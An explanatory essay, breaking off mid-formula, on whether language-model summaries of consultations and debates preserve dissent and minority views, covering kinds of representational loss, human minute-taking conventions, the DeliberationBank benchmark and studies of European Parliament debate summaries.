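# AI Summaries of Deliberation: Do They Preserve Dissent and Minority Views?

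## What a summary of a disagreement has to preserve

In a deliberation, people give views and reasons on a shared question. Committee meetings, parliamentary debates, citizens' assemblies and public consultations are all deliberations, and nearly all of them end in a document far shorter than what the participants said or wrote. People who were not in the room, often including those who make the decision, may read little else. Clerks, civil servants and consultants used to write these documents. Language models, which are AI systems that produce text, now write many of them, largely because the models are cheap and fast. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 essay for Reboot Democracy, Beth Simone Noveck observes that work on public comments that once took teams days or weeks can increasingly take hours. Noveck also warns that every act of compression determines what becomes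 visible to an institution and what disappears.

Dissent here means disagreement with a proposal, with the majority or with the premise of the question, however many people share it. A minority position is a view that few participants hold. The two often coincide, but not always. Most respondents to a consultation may dissent from the government's plan, and a small group may want the plan to go further than anyone else wants.

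Sources disagree about whether language models make minority views easier or harder to preserve. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, holds that AI tools can combine thousands of contributions while preserving minority positions "that would otherwise be submerged". But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that, on two test questions, every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. Both could be true, because Carnegie seems to compare AI tools with a pile of comments that no official has time to read, while the study compares minority opinions with the other opinions in the same summary. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) calls the record "decidedly mixed", and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still lists representing diverse views without false consensus as a research priority.

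Readers of a summary might need to know at least five things about a view expressed in a deliberation: that someone holds it, how strongly they hold it, their reasons, how many people hold it, and who they are. A summary can keep some of these and drop others, and the consequences depend on which ones it drops.

### One hundred comments on a road closure

Suppose a town council proposes to close Mill Street to cars and receives 100 comments. Seventy support the closure, mostly because children walk to school along the street. Twenty oppose it because it costs too much. Ten oppose it on principle because they think the council has no right to close a public road. The difference between the opponents matters because a cheaper scheme might win over the twenty but not the ten.

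Here is a summary that a busy official might accept without a second look:

> Most respondents supported the closure, citing safety on the way to school. Some opposed it because of its cost.

This is *omission*, where a view that participants expressed does not appear in the summary. Both sentences are true, but a councillor who reads them will wrongly conclude that a smaller budget would settle the matter, because readers assume that a summary of objections includes the main kinds of objection. Checking each sentence against the comments would not expose the problem. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, argues more generally that tests for fabricated claims examine an AI system's output, so a fluent summary with no fabrication can pass them all and still exclude minority views and soften dissent. To find the missing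 ten, somebody has to look for each comment in the summary.

The ten do appear in the next version, and so do the numbers:

> Seventy respondents supported the closure. Thirty raised some concerns about its cost and about whether the council should close a public road.

The phrase "some concerns" understates the strength of the opposition. Thirty people asked the council to drop the plan, but a supporter with a few questions might also have "some concerns". This kind of *softening* is harder to prove than omission, because "concerns" is not exactly false (people who oppose a plan do have concerns about it) and reasonable readers will differ over how much the word understates their opposition.

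> Seventy respondents supported the closure. Thirty opposed it as too expensive.

This version restores the opposition to full strength but credits ten people with an argument they never made. *Misattribution* means crediting a view to the wrong person or group, or reversing its direction. Unlike the two earlier versions, this one contains a plainly false statement, so it is the easiest to catch if anyone goes back to the comments. It may also be the most galling to the ten people, who could receive a long reply to a point they do not care about.

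> Respondents welcomed a safer street and want the council to keep the cost of the closure under control.

This version shows *false consensus*, meaning more agreement than the participants had. The twenty objected to the scheme because of its cost, but the sentence presents their objection as a condition attached to general approval. It also leaves out the ten and the counts, so readers can't tell that there were sides at all. The four kinds of loss overlap here, as false consensus usually involves some omission or softening. It needs its own name because the error concerns the group as a whole, and someone checking one contribution at a time can miss it.

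None of these losses was necessary. The following summary has 35 words, 16 more than the one that left the ten out:

> Seventy of 100 respondents supported the closure, mostly for children's safety. Twenty opposed it as too expensive. Ten opposed it on principle, saying the council should not close a public road however little it cost.

Even this 35-word version leaves out where the objectors live. Suppose that eight of the ten live on Mill Street. A councillor would probably want to know that, and might give their objection more weight than their number alone would warrant. With only three positions to cover, the writer has room to add a clause about it. But a national consultation may bring in hundreds of distinct reasons from thousands of people, and a writer with one page then has to leave most of them out or merge them, and needs some rule for doing so.

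### Three ways to divide the space

The most obvious rule is to give each position space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. In a 200-word summary of the Mill Street comments, the supporters would get 140 words, the opponents on cost 40, and the ten opponents on principle 20, just enough to state their objection and the reason for it. In a 50-word summary, the ten would get five words ("Ten opposed it on principle"), with no room for their reason. In a five-sentence summary, their share would be half a sentence, which could easily be rounded down to nothing. Proportional space is therefore fair to the ten in a long summary but may leave them out of a short one.

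The natural alternative is to give each position equal space. The ten would then get about 67 of the 200 words, as many as the seventy. That is ample room for their reasons, but it can mislead in the opposite direction, because two thirds of the text would be arguments against a closure that seventy per cent of respondents wanted. The division also depends heavily on how the writer counts positions. If the writer counts only "for" and "against", the opponents share 100 words and the ten may get very few of them. If the writer splits the supporters' case into safety, noise and air quality, there are five positions and the ten get only 40 words.

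A third rule guarantees a mention to every distinct position and leaves the rest of the space open. The ten would get a sentence however short the summary is, and so would a single respondent with an argument that nobody else made. This becomes a problem at scale, because a summary with four hundred guaranteed mentions is just a list. The rule also protects positions only against omission, so a sentence like "A few raised the question of principle" would satisfy it.

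Computer scientists were working on versions of these rules before language models took over the task. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, studied programs that summarise a mass of tweets by selecting a few of them, and found that most did not fairly represent the groups who had written the tweets. In one collection of some 4,000 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, women had written 62 per cent, and an earlier analysis had found that women mentioned serious side effects, such as heart palpitations, that men did not. A summary with too few of the women's tweets could therefore leave out medical information. Dash and colleagues offered both equal and proportional representation as targets. They also compared fair summarising to the Rooney Rule, under which American football teams must interview ethnic-minority candidates for head-coaching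 jobs. The "soft" form of such a policy means outreach, which any summarising program satisfies trivially because every tweet is a candidate for selection. The "hard" form reserves places, and guaranteeing a view one mention is the smallest reservation possible.

*Fairness for Whom?* (2021) traces equal representation to the moral idea of redressing undeserved inequalities, whereas proportional representation requires only that the summary have the same mix as the input. A summary cannot meet both standards when the groups differ in size. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) adopts the proportional standard for unequal inputs, so if 70 per cent of the input comes from one political side and 30 per cent from the other, a summary divided evenly between them counts as unfair. Only an even division would be fair under the equal standard. *Fair Abstractive Summarization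 of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) defines both standards and lets users set a different target.

Stating the counts in the summary removes part of the conflict. Once readers know that the split is 70, 20 and 10, the writer can give the ten enough room to explain themselves without making them look like a third of the town. There is also reason to be wary of proportionality in consultations, because people choose whether to respond, so 70 comments out of 100 are weak evidence of what the whole town thinks. A council that wants to know how many residents support the closure would do better with a survey. The comments can give it reasons, including some it had not thought of, and a reason is no less relevant because ten people gave it rather than seventy. The argument for proportion is much stronger in a record of a vote, where the numbers decide the outcome.

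### How human records treat dissent

Institutions that kept records long before language models have settled these questions in different ways. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the manual of procedure that many American assemblies follow, is the strictest. Michigan State University's *What Belongs in the Minutes?* explains to members who wanted summaries of debate in their minutes that the manual mainly requires a record of what the meeting did, not what members said. The manual's companion volume lists attempts to summarise the arguments among secretaries' most frequent mistakes. Minutes of this kind for a council meeting on Mill Street would record that the motion to close the street passed. They would leave out the ten, along with everybody else's reasons, but would mislead nobody, because they are not presented as a report of the debate. Whether leaving out a view is a fault depends on what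 readers are told the record contains.

British university practice is more flexible. Loughborough University's *Committee Minutes*, a guide for note-takers, recommends recording only the decision for some items, the points raised in discussion for others, and the full reasons for items such as financial matters and staffing. It generally advises against attributing comments to individuals unless they spoke in the context of their role. Minutes that follow this advice deliberately omit one of the five properties, who held the view, even when they record the reasons in full.

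When committees in the US House of Representatives send bills to the full House with a written report, dissenting members can write their own text for it. Under the rule as it stood in the 117th Congress, if a member gave notice in time that they intended to file minority or dissenting views, all committee members got at least two more days to submit theirs, and the report had to include them (Hudiburg and Davis, 2022, *House Committee Reports*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* adds that those who submit such views sign them, although nobody in the majority need sign the report itself. This gives the majority's drafters almost no way to soften the dissent. But dissenters have to know the rule, give notice and do the writing, which respondents to a public consultation are rarely in a position to do.

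Central bank minutes come closest to what a summary of a large consultation would need, since they report a discussion and have to convey roughly how many people took each view. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, uses a set of quantity words for this. *The FOMC meeting minutes* (Josselyn and Meade, 2017) ranks them from "all" and "all but one" through "most", "many", "some", "several" and "few" to "a couple" and "one". ("A number of" is unranked because it means more than one person but no particular size.) Such words made up about 0.7 per cent of the text in the years studied. At that rate, minutes of 9,500 words, the approximate average in 2016, would contain fewer than 70 of them.

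The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for July use words such as "most" and "several" to indicate roughly how many participants held a view. "Most participants" supported leaving the interest rate alone. "Several" favoured raising it by a quarter of a percentage point because price pressures looked broad based, and "a few" of those thought that acting now would help avoid a steeper series of rises later. Participants include regional Reserve Bank presidents who have no vote that year. The minutes then record the nine-to-three vote, name the three who voted against (Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan) and state what they would have preferred. A reader learns the dissenting view, the reasons for it, its approximate support and, among those who voted, who held it.

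The same conventions can record reluctance within the majority. Rogers (2026), in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*, quotes a passage on "a few participants" who backed the October decision to hold the rate but "viewed the decision as a close call". A vote count alone would not have distinguished them from the firmest supporters. The conventions also don't seem to require long minutes. Cooper-Ohm and O'Trakoun (2026), in *Micro Minutes*, found that the minutes of June and July 2026, the first two meetings under a new chair, were the shortest since September 2008, but the July minutes still have the graded words and the named dissents.

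The Bank of England now goes further. Its rate-setting committee split five to four in November 2025, and *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025) includes a paragraph of reasons under each of the nine members' names, which the Bank had never published before, according to Reuters. The five who voted to hold the rate had different reasons. Four worried that inflation would persist, while the governor, Andrew Bailey, judged that the risks had become more balanced and wanted to wait for more evidence. "Five members voted to hold" is accurate but leaves out this difference, much as "thirty opposed the closure" leaves out the difference between the twenty and the ten. Giving each person a paragraph is practical for nine members but not for five thousand respondents.

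### How a language model writes a summary

A human minute-taker who follows one of these conventions knows which properties of a view to write down. A language model instead generates a summary one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Software first splits the comments and an instruction, such as "summarise these responses in 200 words", into tokens. From these, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, appends it and repeats the process until the summary is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's training, first on enormous amounts of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers, which shape the sort of summary it tends to produce.

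A model can write a summary without counting the comments. It may write "most respondents" because most comments lean that way or because summaries of consultations often begin with those words, and the reader can't tell which from the phrase. Many current systems can, if someone sets them up to, label every comment and then run a small program to count the labels, which makes the counts as accurate as the labels.

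Large consultations bring a further risk, because the comments may not all fit into the model's input. A common solution is hierarchical summarisation, in which the system summarises each contribution, combines those summaries in batches, and then combines the results. If the Mill Street comments were split into ten batches of ten, with one objection on principle in each, a model that drops points made by only one person in a batch would drop the objection every time. The final step would then have no record of a position that a tenth of the respondents held.

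Mahajan suggests a more general cause, that models learn the statistical patterns of their training text, which puts rare viewpoints at a disadvantage. This is plausible, but Mahajan's measurements cannot confirm it because they compare finished summaries with the original comments and include no data on the models' internal workings.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

When a program summarises by picking out whole tweets, anyone can count whose tweets it picked. But a language model writes new sentences, and one sentence may draw on forty comments or on none, so researchers need another way to decide whether a given comment made it into the summary. Many of them use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that represents a text. The model that produces these lists is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If each list is pictured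 as an arrow from a common starting point, the arrows for texts on related matters point in roughly the same direction.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For embeddings *a* and *b* it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the length of the arrow. The value is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Take a toy case with only two numbers per text. If a comment has the embedding (2, 1) and a summary sentence has (1, 2), the multiplication gives 2 + 2 = 4, each arrow has length √5, and the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. A comment at (2, −1) would score 0 against the same sentence.

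Coverage, the degree to which a summary reflects a given contribution, can then become a number. Mahajan compares each participant's text with every sentence of the summary and keeps the highest similarity:

*c*(*i*) = max over *j* of cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ),

where *e*ᵢ is the embedding of participant *i*'s text and *s*ⱼ that of the summary's *j*th sentence. Taking the maximum makes sense, because a comment about cost needs one sentence about cost and it does not matter how far it lies from the others. Applied to the Mill Street summary that left out the ten, the measure should give the comments on cost a high score. The comments on principle should score lower, though nowhere near zero, since they too are about opposition to closing a road. Someone therefore has to choose the score below which a comment counts as missing, and the number of missing people depends on that choice.

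The measure works best for detecting omissions. It is much weaker on the other losses, because embeddings capture a text's topic more reliably than its position. "The council should close Mill Street" and "The council should not close Mill Street" share a topic and nearly all their words. Many embedding models place them close together, so a comment can score highly even when the summary states its opposite. "Opposed the closure" and "had some concerns about the closure" are likely to be close as well. The formula also looks at one contribution at a time, so it cannot detect when a summary gets the proportions wrong. For these failures, researchers rely on human raters or on an automatic judge, a second language model that reads the comments and the summary and assigns a score, but may have blind spots of its own.

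## Eighteen models summarising 3,000 written opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, published by Shenzhe Zhu, Shu Yang and colleagues in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, found that every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The researchers scored the summaries with an automatic judge and identified unusual opinions with embeddings, so the finding can be no more reliable than those two methods.

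### Where the opinions and ratings came from

Zhu and colleagues asked 3,000 people in the United States about American public life, with 300 people answering each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone and whether it should accept more refugees. The other five were open-ended and covered tipping, internet influencers, cuts to academic funding, the rapid turnover of smartphones, and how AI had changed the respondent's life. Each person wrote a single opinion without discussing it with anyone, so the resulting dataset, DeliberationBank, resembles a written consultation more than a meeting, where people answer each other and sometimes change their minds.

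Five models then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions, and the researchers recruited another 4,500 people to rate them, six per summary. Each rater wrote their own opinion on the question, then read a summary and scored it from one to five on representativeness (how fully it reflected their own perspective), informativeness (how much useful information it gave), neutrality (how balanced it was) and policy approval (whether they would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions). Each rater also compared the summary with another one on the same question.

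Asking people about their own views is a sensible way to measure representation, because they are well placed to notice when a summary has softened a view they hold, which cosine similarity would probably miss. But the raters were not the people whose opinions the models had summarised. A rater whose view was missing from a summary would give the same low rating whether the model had omitted it or nobody in the batch had expressed it.

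### Training a judge

The full benchmark covers eighteen models, eleven batch sizes from 10 to 300 opinions, and three summaries per batch. Each summary gets a separate set of scores for every opinion in its batch, which makes roughly 700,000 opinion-summary pairs, far too many for human raters to score.

The researchers tested whether general-purpose language models could do the rating instead of people, by trying several on 900 rating tasks that people had already completed. They measured agreement between the models' ratings and people's by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. No model got above 0.4 on any of the four qualities, and the best overall average, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 0.20.

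They therefore trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge. They adapted DeBERTa, a small language model from 2020, to output scores instead of text, and trained it on 3,600 human rating tasks to predict the four scores from the question, the rater's opinion and the summary. On the 900 tasks held back for testing, its correlation with the human ratings was about 0.48. It took about 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the general models took more than eight.

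A correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the human ratings (0.48² ≈ 0.23). Some of the rest must be ordinary disagreement among raters, which no judge could predict. But 0.48 probably overstates how well the judge would do on new summaries. Each summary had six raters and the researchers divided the rating tasks at random, so the judge had already trained on other people's ratings of nearly every summary in the test. They also tried the judge on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, and its rank correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 on informativeness. A council that ran DeliberationJudge on its own consultation would probably get correlations closer to the lower figures.

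There are other reasons to be cautious about the judge. A larger version of DeBERTa, trained on the same ratings, reached a correlation of only 0.16 on representativeness, against 0.50 for the version the researchers chose. They suggest that the smaller model balances capacity and generalisation better. That may be right, but it is uncomfortable that the results depend so much on the choice of base model. The chosen model's lead over general models is also smaller on representativeness, the quality that matters most for minorities, where GPT-5 reached 0.42 after seeing five worked examples. Zhu and colleagues propose that others could use the judge as a reward for training summarisers, which would make its errors matter more.

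Newer general models may be better judges, but they can still disagree badly with each other. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the same 1,000 summaries for invented content. GPT-5.2 flagged none, so anyone using it alone would have reported a perfect record, but Claude flagged 25.5 per cent. Human annotators reviewed 100 of the cases where the models disagreed and sided with Claude in 84 per cent of them. These summaries did not come from deliberations, and inventing content is a different fault from leaving out a view.

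### A narrow ranking and a plateau

GPT-5-Mini had the highest average score on the benchmark across the four qualities, 0.622, and Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, had the lowest, 0.550. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 scored within 0.01 of GPT-5-Mini.

These numbers are easy to misread, because 0 and 1 do not correspond to the worst and best ratings. To combine the ratings with the comparisons, the researchers put both on a scale from −1 to 7, of which ordinary ratings occupy only the stretch from 1 to 5. They then compressed the whole scale:

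score = (rating + 1) / 8.

A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, so each rating point equals 0.125. GPT-5-Mini's score of 0.622 is therefore about 4.0 out of 5, and Qwen3-0.6B's score of 0.550 is 3.4.

A little under 0.6 of a point is a small difference between a leading model of 2025 and one that can run on a phone. Even a tiny model may be able to write a decent summary of short comments, or the judge may be poor at telling good summaries from mediocre ones. There is little evidence on how well the judge does this, because the researchers could compare its ranking with a human one for only five models. On representativeness, the rank correlation was 0.60, and a random ordering of the five models would match the human ranking at least that well about one time in six. The published margins of error, mostly around ±0.004, reflect variation in the judge's scores and not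 the chance that the judge is wrong, so the order of the top few models means very little.

Scores rose as the batches grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models fail to use larger inputs, but scores could also have levelled off because most of the common points have appeared by the hundredth opinion. The initial rise is odd, since ten opinions ought to be easier to cover than a hundred. Larger batches may lead to more detailed summaries, which would score better on informativeness and raise the average.

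Whatever its cause, the plateau doesn't justify an official summarising only a random sample of 100 comments from a large consultation. A sample of that size will miss a view held by one person in a hundred about 37 per cent of the time.

The study's abstract also warns that the order of the input can bias a summary, but the revised version contains a test that points the other way. The researchers gave two models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B, lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent trend in representativeness from the top of the list to the bottom. The introduction to the revised version nevertheless still lists sensitivity to input order among the study's findings. (Lists of short comments are in any case a poor guide to order effects among speakers in a parliamentary debate.)

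### Two ways to find a minority

To test how models treat minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One was whether the Trump administration's tariff policy would be good or bad for the American economy and society. The other was how AI had changed the respondent's life. This second question contains no proposal to oppose, so an unusual answer is not necessarily dissent.

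The researchers first let respondents classify themselves, counting as a minority anyone who thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Respondents had to guess, because they did not know how others had answered, and they were guessing about the whole country rather than about the 1,000 people whose comments the models would summarise. One self-declared minority respondent was unsure what the tariffs would do and wanted more data, a view that the researchers describe as similar to many mainstream answers.

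The alternative was to look for comments unlike the others. A program turned each comment into an embedding of 384 numbers, then grouped the tariff comments by stance (positive, negative or neutral) and the AI comments into eight topics. Within each group, it calculated a *local outlier factor* for every comment, which compares how crowded the space is around the comment with how crowded it is around its twenty nearest neighbours. The factor is close to 1 if both are about equally crowded, and well above 1 if the neighbours are packed together and the comment is some way off. Similarly, a farmhouse two miles from the next house is an outlier if the nearest houses are all in a dense village, but not if every farm in the district is that isolated. For tariffs, the researchers labelled the tenth of comments with the highest factors in each stance group as minority opinions, 108 in all.

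Because the program compares comments only within a stance or topic, it finds unusual reasons and experiences rather than unpopular positions. One outlier argued that tariffs were good for public discourse because they restart conversations about race. Another used AI to help ferment kombucha. A minister might want to know about the argument on race, but leaving the kombucha comment out of a national summary would matter to few readers. The program also counts a fixed tenth of each group as the minority, even if everyone in the group agrees.

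The two definitions covered largely different people. On each question, under ten per cent of those who met at least one definition met both. For tariffs, the overlap seems to be about 18 people out of 1,000, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

Both definitions can miss the most obvious kind of minority, a sizeable group with an unpopular position. Suppose that a hundred of the 1,000 respondents had made the same objection in similar words. Their comments would have been close together in the embedding space, so probably none would have counted as an outlier. If they believed that most Americans agreed with them, they would not have called themselves a minority either. Yet they would be as large a share of the respondents as the ten people on Mill Street, whom a councillor would want to know about.

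### How large is a gap of 0.04?

Self-declared minority opinions scored lower on representativeness than the rest for every model, and outlier opinions scored lower for most models. The researchers then repeated the outlier test on all ten original questions, with 300 opinions for each. To check whether group size alone lowered the scores, they also tested random groups of the same size as the outlier groups, which showed almost no gap.

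| Group compared with the rest | Question | Gap, 0–1 scale | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared minority | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Self-declared minority | AI in daily life | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Outliers | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Outliers | AI in daily life | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Outliers | All ten | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Random groups | All ten | 0.001 | 0.01 |

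Zhu and colleagues stress that the gap for outliers is 34 times the gap for random groups. This ratio is good evidence that the outlier gap is not noise, but it does not show how large that gap is. The gap for random groups is close to zero, and dividing by such a small number nearly always gives a large ratio.

The rating points are more informative. Being an outlier lowers an opinion's representativeness rating by 0.04, or about a third of a point on a five-point scale. That is a good part of the gap between the best and worst of the eighteen models, which is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.1.

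An average gap of a third of a point could arise in very different ways. Every minority opinion might come through slightly weaker than it should. Or nine in ten might come through as well as anybody else's while the tenth falls three points, from "mostly represented" to "not represented", which also averages out at 0.3. The people in that tenth would have been left out completely. A decision-maker would care a great deal about which had happened, but the averages don't show it.

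### Could the judge be producing the gap?

The judge may underrate how well summaries represent unusual opinions, because it was trained on ratings from people whose own opinions were not in the batch. A rater with an unusual opinion would often have found it missing from the summary because nobody in the batch had expressed it, and would have correctly given a low rating. A judge trained on thousands of such cases could learn to give unusual opinions low scores even when the summary contains them. The random groups cannot rule this out because they consist mostly of ordinary opinions.

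The gap for outliers on the ten questions ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the eighteen models, which fits this suspicion. The models differ enormously in size and ability, so one might expect some to handle rare opinions much better than others, but the same judge evaluated all their summaries. The researchers instead take the consistency as a sign that the problem is universal.

However, many self-declared minority opinions were not unusual in content, and they also scored lower. A shortcut based on unusual content would not explain that, although the judge might have learned a similar shortcut for hesitant or unclear comments, which the researchers say were common in this group. At least some of the gap is probably real, because a summary of 1,000 comments has to leave out most of the details, and rare ones are likely to be among them.

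Researchers could test this by adding a sentence that fully states an unusual opinion to some summaries and checking whether the judge's score for that opinion rises to the usual level. A better test would be to have the people who wrote the unusual opinions rate the summaries. Until then, the study is fair evidence that the models of 2025 covered unusual opinions somewhat less well, but weak evidence of how much less.

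The finding also applies only to models that were not told to look for minority views. The prompt was for "an overall summary of the comments", with percentages instead of absolute numbers for any statistics, and did not mention minority views or disagreement. Asking for positions that few people hold might narrow the gap considerably, or might just produce a vague final sentence about "other views". None of the four scores measured whether the percentages were correct, so a summary could have misstated the size of a minority and still scored well.

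### Rare arguments in earlier and later tests

Some older evidence does not depend on a trained judge. In *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*, Van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues (2024) tested programs that reduce many arguments to a short list of key points and then match each argument to the point it supports. They used two collections from debate websites and one from a public consultation on COVID-19 policy. People had already matched the arguments to key points, so the researchers could check the programs' matches directly.

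They then repeated the test on only the key points with the fewest arguments behind them. Performance fell, mainly on the two debate collections. ChatGPT, the only general-purpose model in the test, did worse on these rare points in all three collections, while one specialised program was almost unaffected in one of them. Even in the original test, ChatGPT was poor at matching arguments to key points. It scored between 0.17 and 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.61 to 0.82 for the best specialised program on each collection. It was much better at writing key points, which is a concern because a fluent list can hide arguments matched to the wrong points.

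The rare arguments also differed from the common ones in content, not just in wording. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* reports that, in the COVID-19 consultation, 64 per cent of the noun phrases in the rarer arguments never appeared in the more common ones, though the small size of the collection, only about 200 arguments, will have inflated the figure. Van der Meer (2025), in *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence*, adds that standard evaluations usually miss errors on rare arguments, presumably because the common arguments dominate the average.

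The version of ChatGPT in that study is long obsolete, the eighteen models in DeliberationBank are no longer current, and nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark on the models of 2026. The nearest thing is a test of sorting comments rather than summarising them. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. All four identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 93 to 96 per cent accuracy, measured against 150 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand. But when the models had to name each comment's main argument, GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced over 230 themes on average, Llama 3.3 produced 162 and Mistral Medium 137. Some of this difference is vocabulary, since two models can give the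 same argument different names. Even so, one model may give an argument its own theme while another includes it in a broader one, and measuring accuracy on support and opposition would not reveal this.

Deciding what to keep therefore seems harder for current models than recognising which side people are on, which is probably not their main problem. Some researchers want to take that decision away from the model that writes the text. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, worked with film reviews, where critics often contradict each other about the plot or the acting. GPT-5 and Qwen-14B summarised the disagreement reasonably well when they combined the reviews themselves, but the same method worked much worse with smaller or differently trained models. The researchers then had a program extract each critic's verdict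 on seven aspects of the film and merge the verdicts by a formula, so the language model only had to put the result into words. This brought the weaker models close to the stronger ones. However, the formula picks the compromise closest to the individual reviews overall, so one critic's strong dislike of the plot could still be lost in a favourable or "mixed" verdict.

Another approach is to control the model's input. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) argues that models give majority views too much weight unless the mix of opinions in the input is controlled. Its method classifies the opinions and draws a small sample that reflects the overall mix. This should protect a minority better than a purely random sample, as long as the classification recognises the minority as a category.

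*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) replaces the written summary with a few of the participants' own opinions, presented unchanged and each representing roughly the same number of people. It cites the DeliberationBank finding on minorities as one reason for this approach. This prevents anyone's words from being softened, but if seven opinions are selected, a view held by one person in a hundred would still have little claim to a place.

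## European Parliament debates: whose speeches reach the summary

Speeches in a parliamentary debate, unlike anonymous comments, come in a fixed order and from named members, whom voters may want to hold to what they said. A summariser can therefore leave out members because of when they spoke, or attribute one member's argument to another. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), a report on a meeting of its data science group, gives preliminary figures in which about 88 per cent of parliaments report using AI for some purpose, though many of those uses are probably unrelated to summaries.

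Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, tested whether a reader of an AI summary could learn what each member of the European Parliament had argued. The study exists in two versions with different data. The first, from July 2025, used four models and 2,976 speeches from 93 debates held between 2019 and 2025. The revision, from April 2026, used five models, including GPT-5, and 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006. The five models summarised these debates in four ways, producing 2,000 summaries. The researchers presumably chose older debates because the Parliament still published official translations of every speech then, which let them compare summaries of the originals with summaries of the translations. Debates that old are a poor sample of today's politics, but the main result appears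 in both versions, so it doesn't depend on the age of the speeches.

### Rebuilding a speech from the summary

Standard ways of scoring a summary are badly suited to debates. One of the oldest counts how many of the source's words reappear in the summary. Suppose three councillors debate closing Mill Street, and the full record reads: "Ahmed supports the closure. Brown opposes the closure. Clark wants a trial." The record has twelve words, and three possible summaries would score as follows.

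| Summary | Source words that reappear |
|---|---|
| Brown supports the closure. Ahmed opposes the closure. Clark wants a trial. | 100% |
| Ahmed supports the closure. Brown opposes the closure. | 67% |
| Ahmed is in favour of shutting the road, Brown is against it, and Clark would like to test it first. | 33% |

The only faithful summary gets the lowest score, and the one that swaps two people's positions gets a perfect score. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point with a three-speaker toy debate about doughnuts, in which standard metrics penalize a paraphrase more than reversing a speaker's position or leaving a speaker out. Measures that compare embeddings penalize paraphrase less, but they do little to catch the swap, because both names and both positions still appear in the text.

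Cunningham and colleagues therefore score each speaker separately. In the 2025 version, a model first turns every speech into a short structured record with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, the argument for it, any proposal and a few quotations. The model then writes the debate summary from these records. A different model, Qwen3, receives only the summary and a speaker's name, and tries to rebuild that speaker's record. If the summary never mentioned the speaker, the rebuilt record should be empty. A program then compares the rebuilt record with the original.

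The comparison uses BERTScore, which works like the cosine measure described earlier but at the level of words. For each word (or piece of a word) in the rebuilt record, the program finds the most similar one in the original, and the average of these similarities is the *precision*. Doing the same from the original to the rebuilt record gives the *recall*. The final score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

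Low recall means the summary omits much of what the speaker said. Low precision means it attributes things to the speaker that the speech does not support, which is misattribution or some other misrepresentation.

To test whether Qwen3 was losing the information, the researchers had four models rebuild the same 147 speeches from seven summaries. The scores from any two models had a correlation of at least 0.74. Qwen3's reconstructions also matched the debate summaries closely, with an average precision of 0.80, so most of the loss seems to have happened during summarization. The four models could still share a mistake, which may be why the revised study added a human annotation task.

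Two weaknesses remain. In the 2025 version, the program compares the rebuilt record with the first record, not with the speech itself, so if a model softened "I will vote against this" into "raised concerns" at the first step, the score would not fall. BERTScore also has trouble with negation because it relies on embeddings, so the method detects missing speakers well but is weaker at detecting reversed positions. A summary that leaves Brown out will score badly for Brown, but one that has Brown supporting the closure, for Brown's own reasons and in much the same vocabulary, might score rather well.

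### The middle of the debate

Every model covered some parts of a debate better than others. In the 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 represented early speakers most faithfully. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Phi-4, favoured the last speakers, and many speakers in the middle scored about zero, meaning that the summary preserved almost nothing of their speeches. The revision found the same neglect of the middle. GPT-5 was the least affected of its five models, while the small ones again almost ignored the middle.

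Cunningham and colleagues describe the pattern with a regression, which fits a smooth curve to the scores. If *x* is a speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, and μ is the expected score, then

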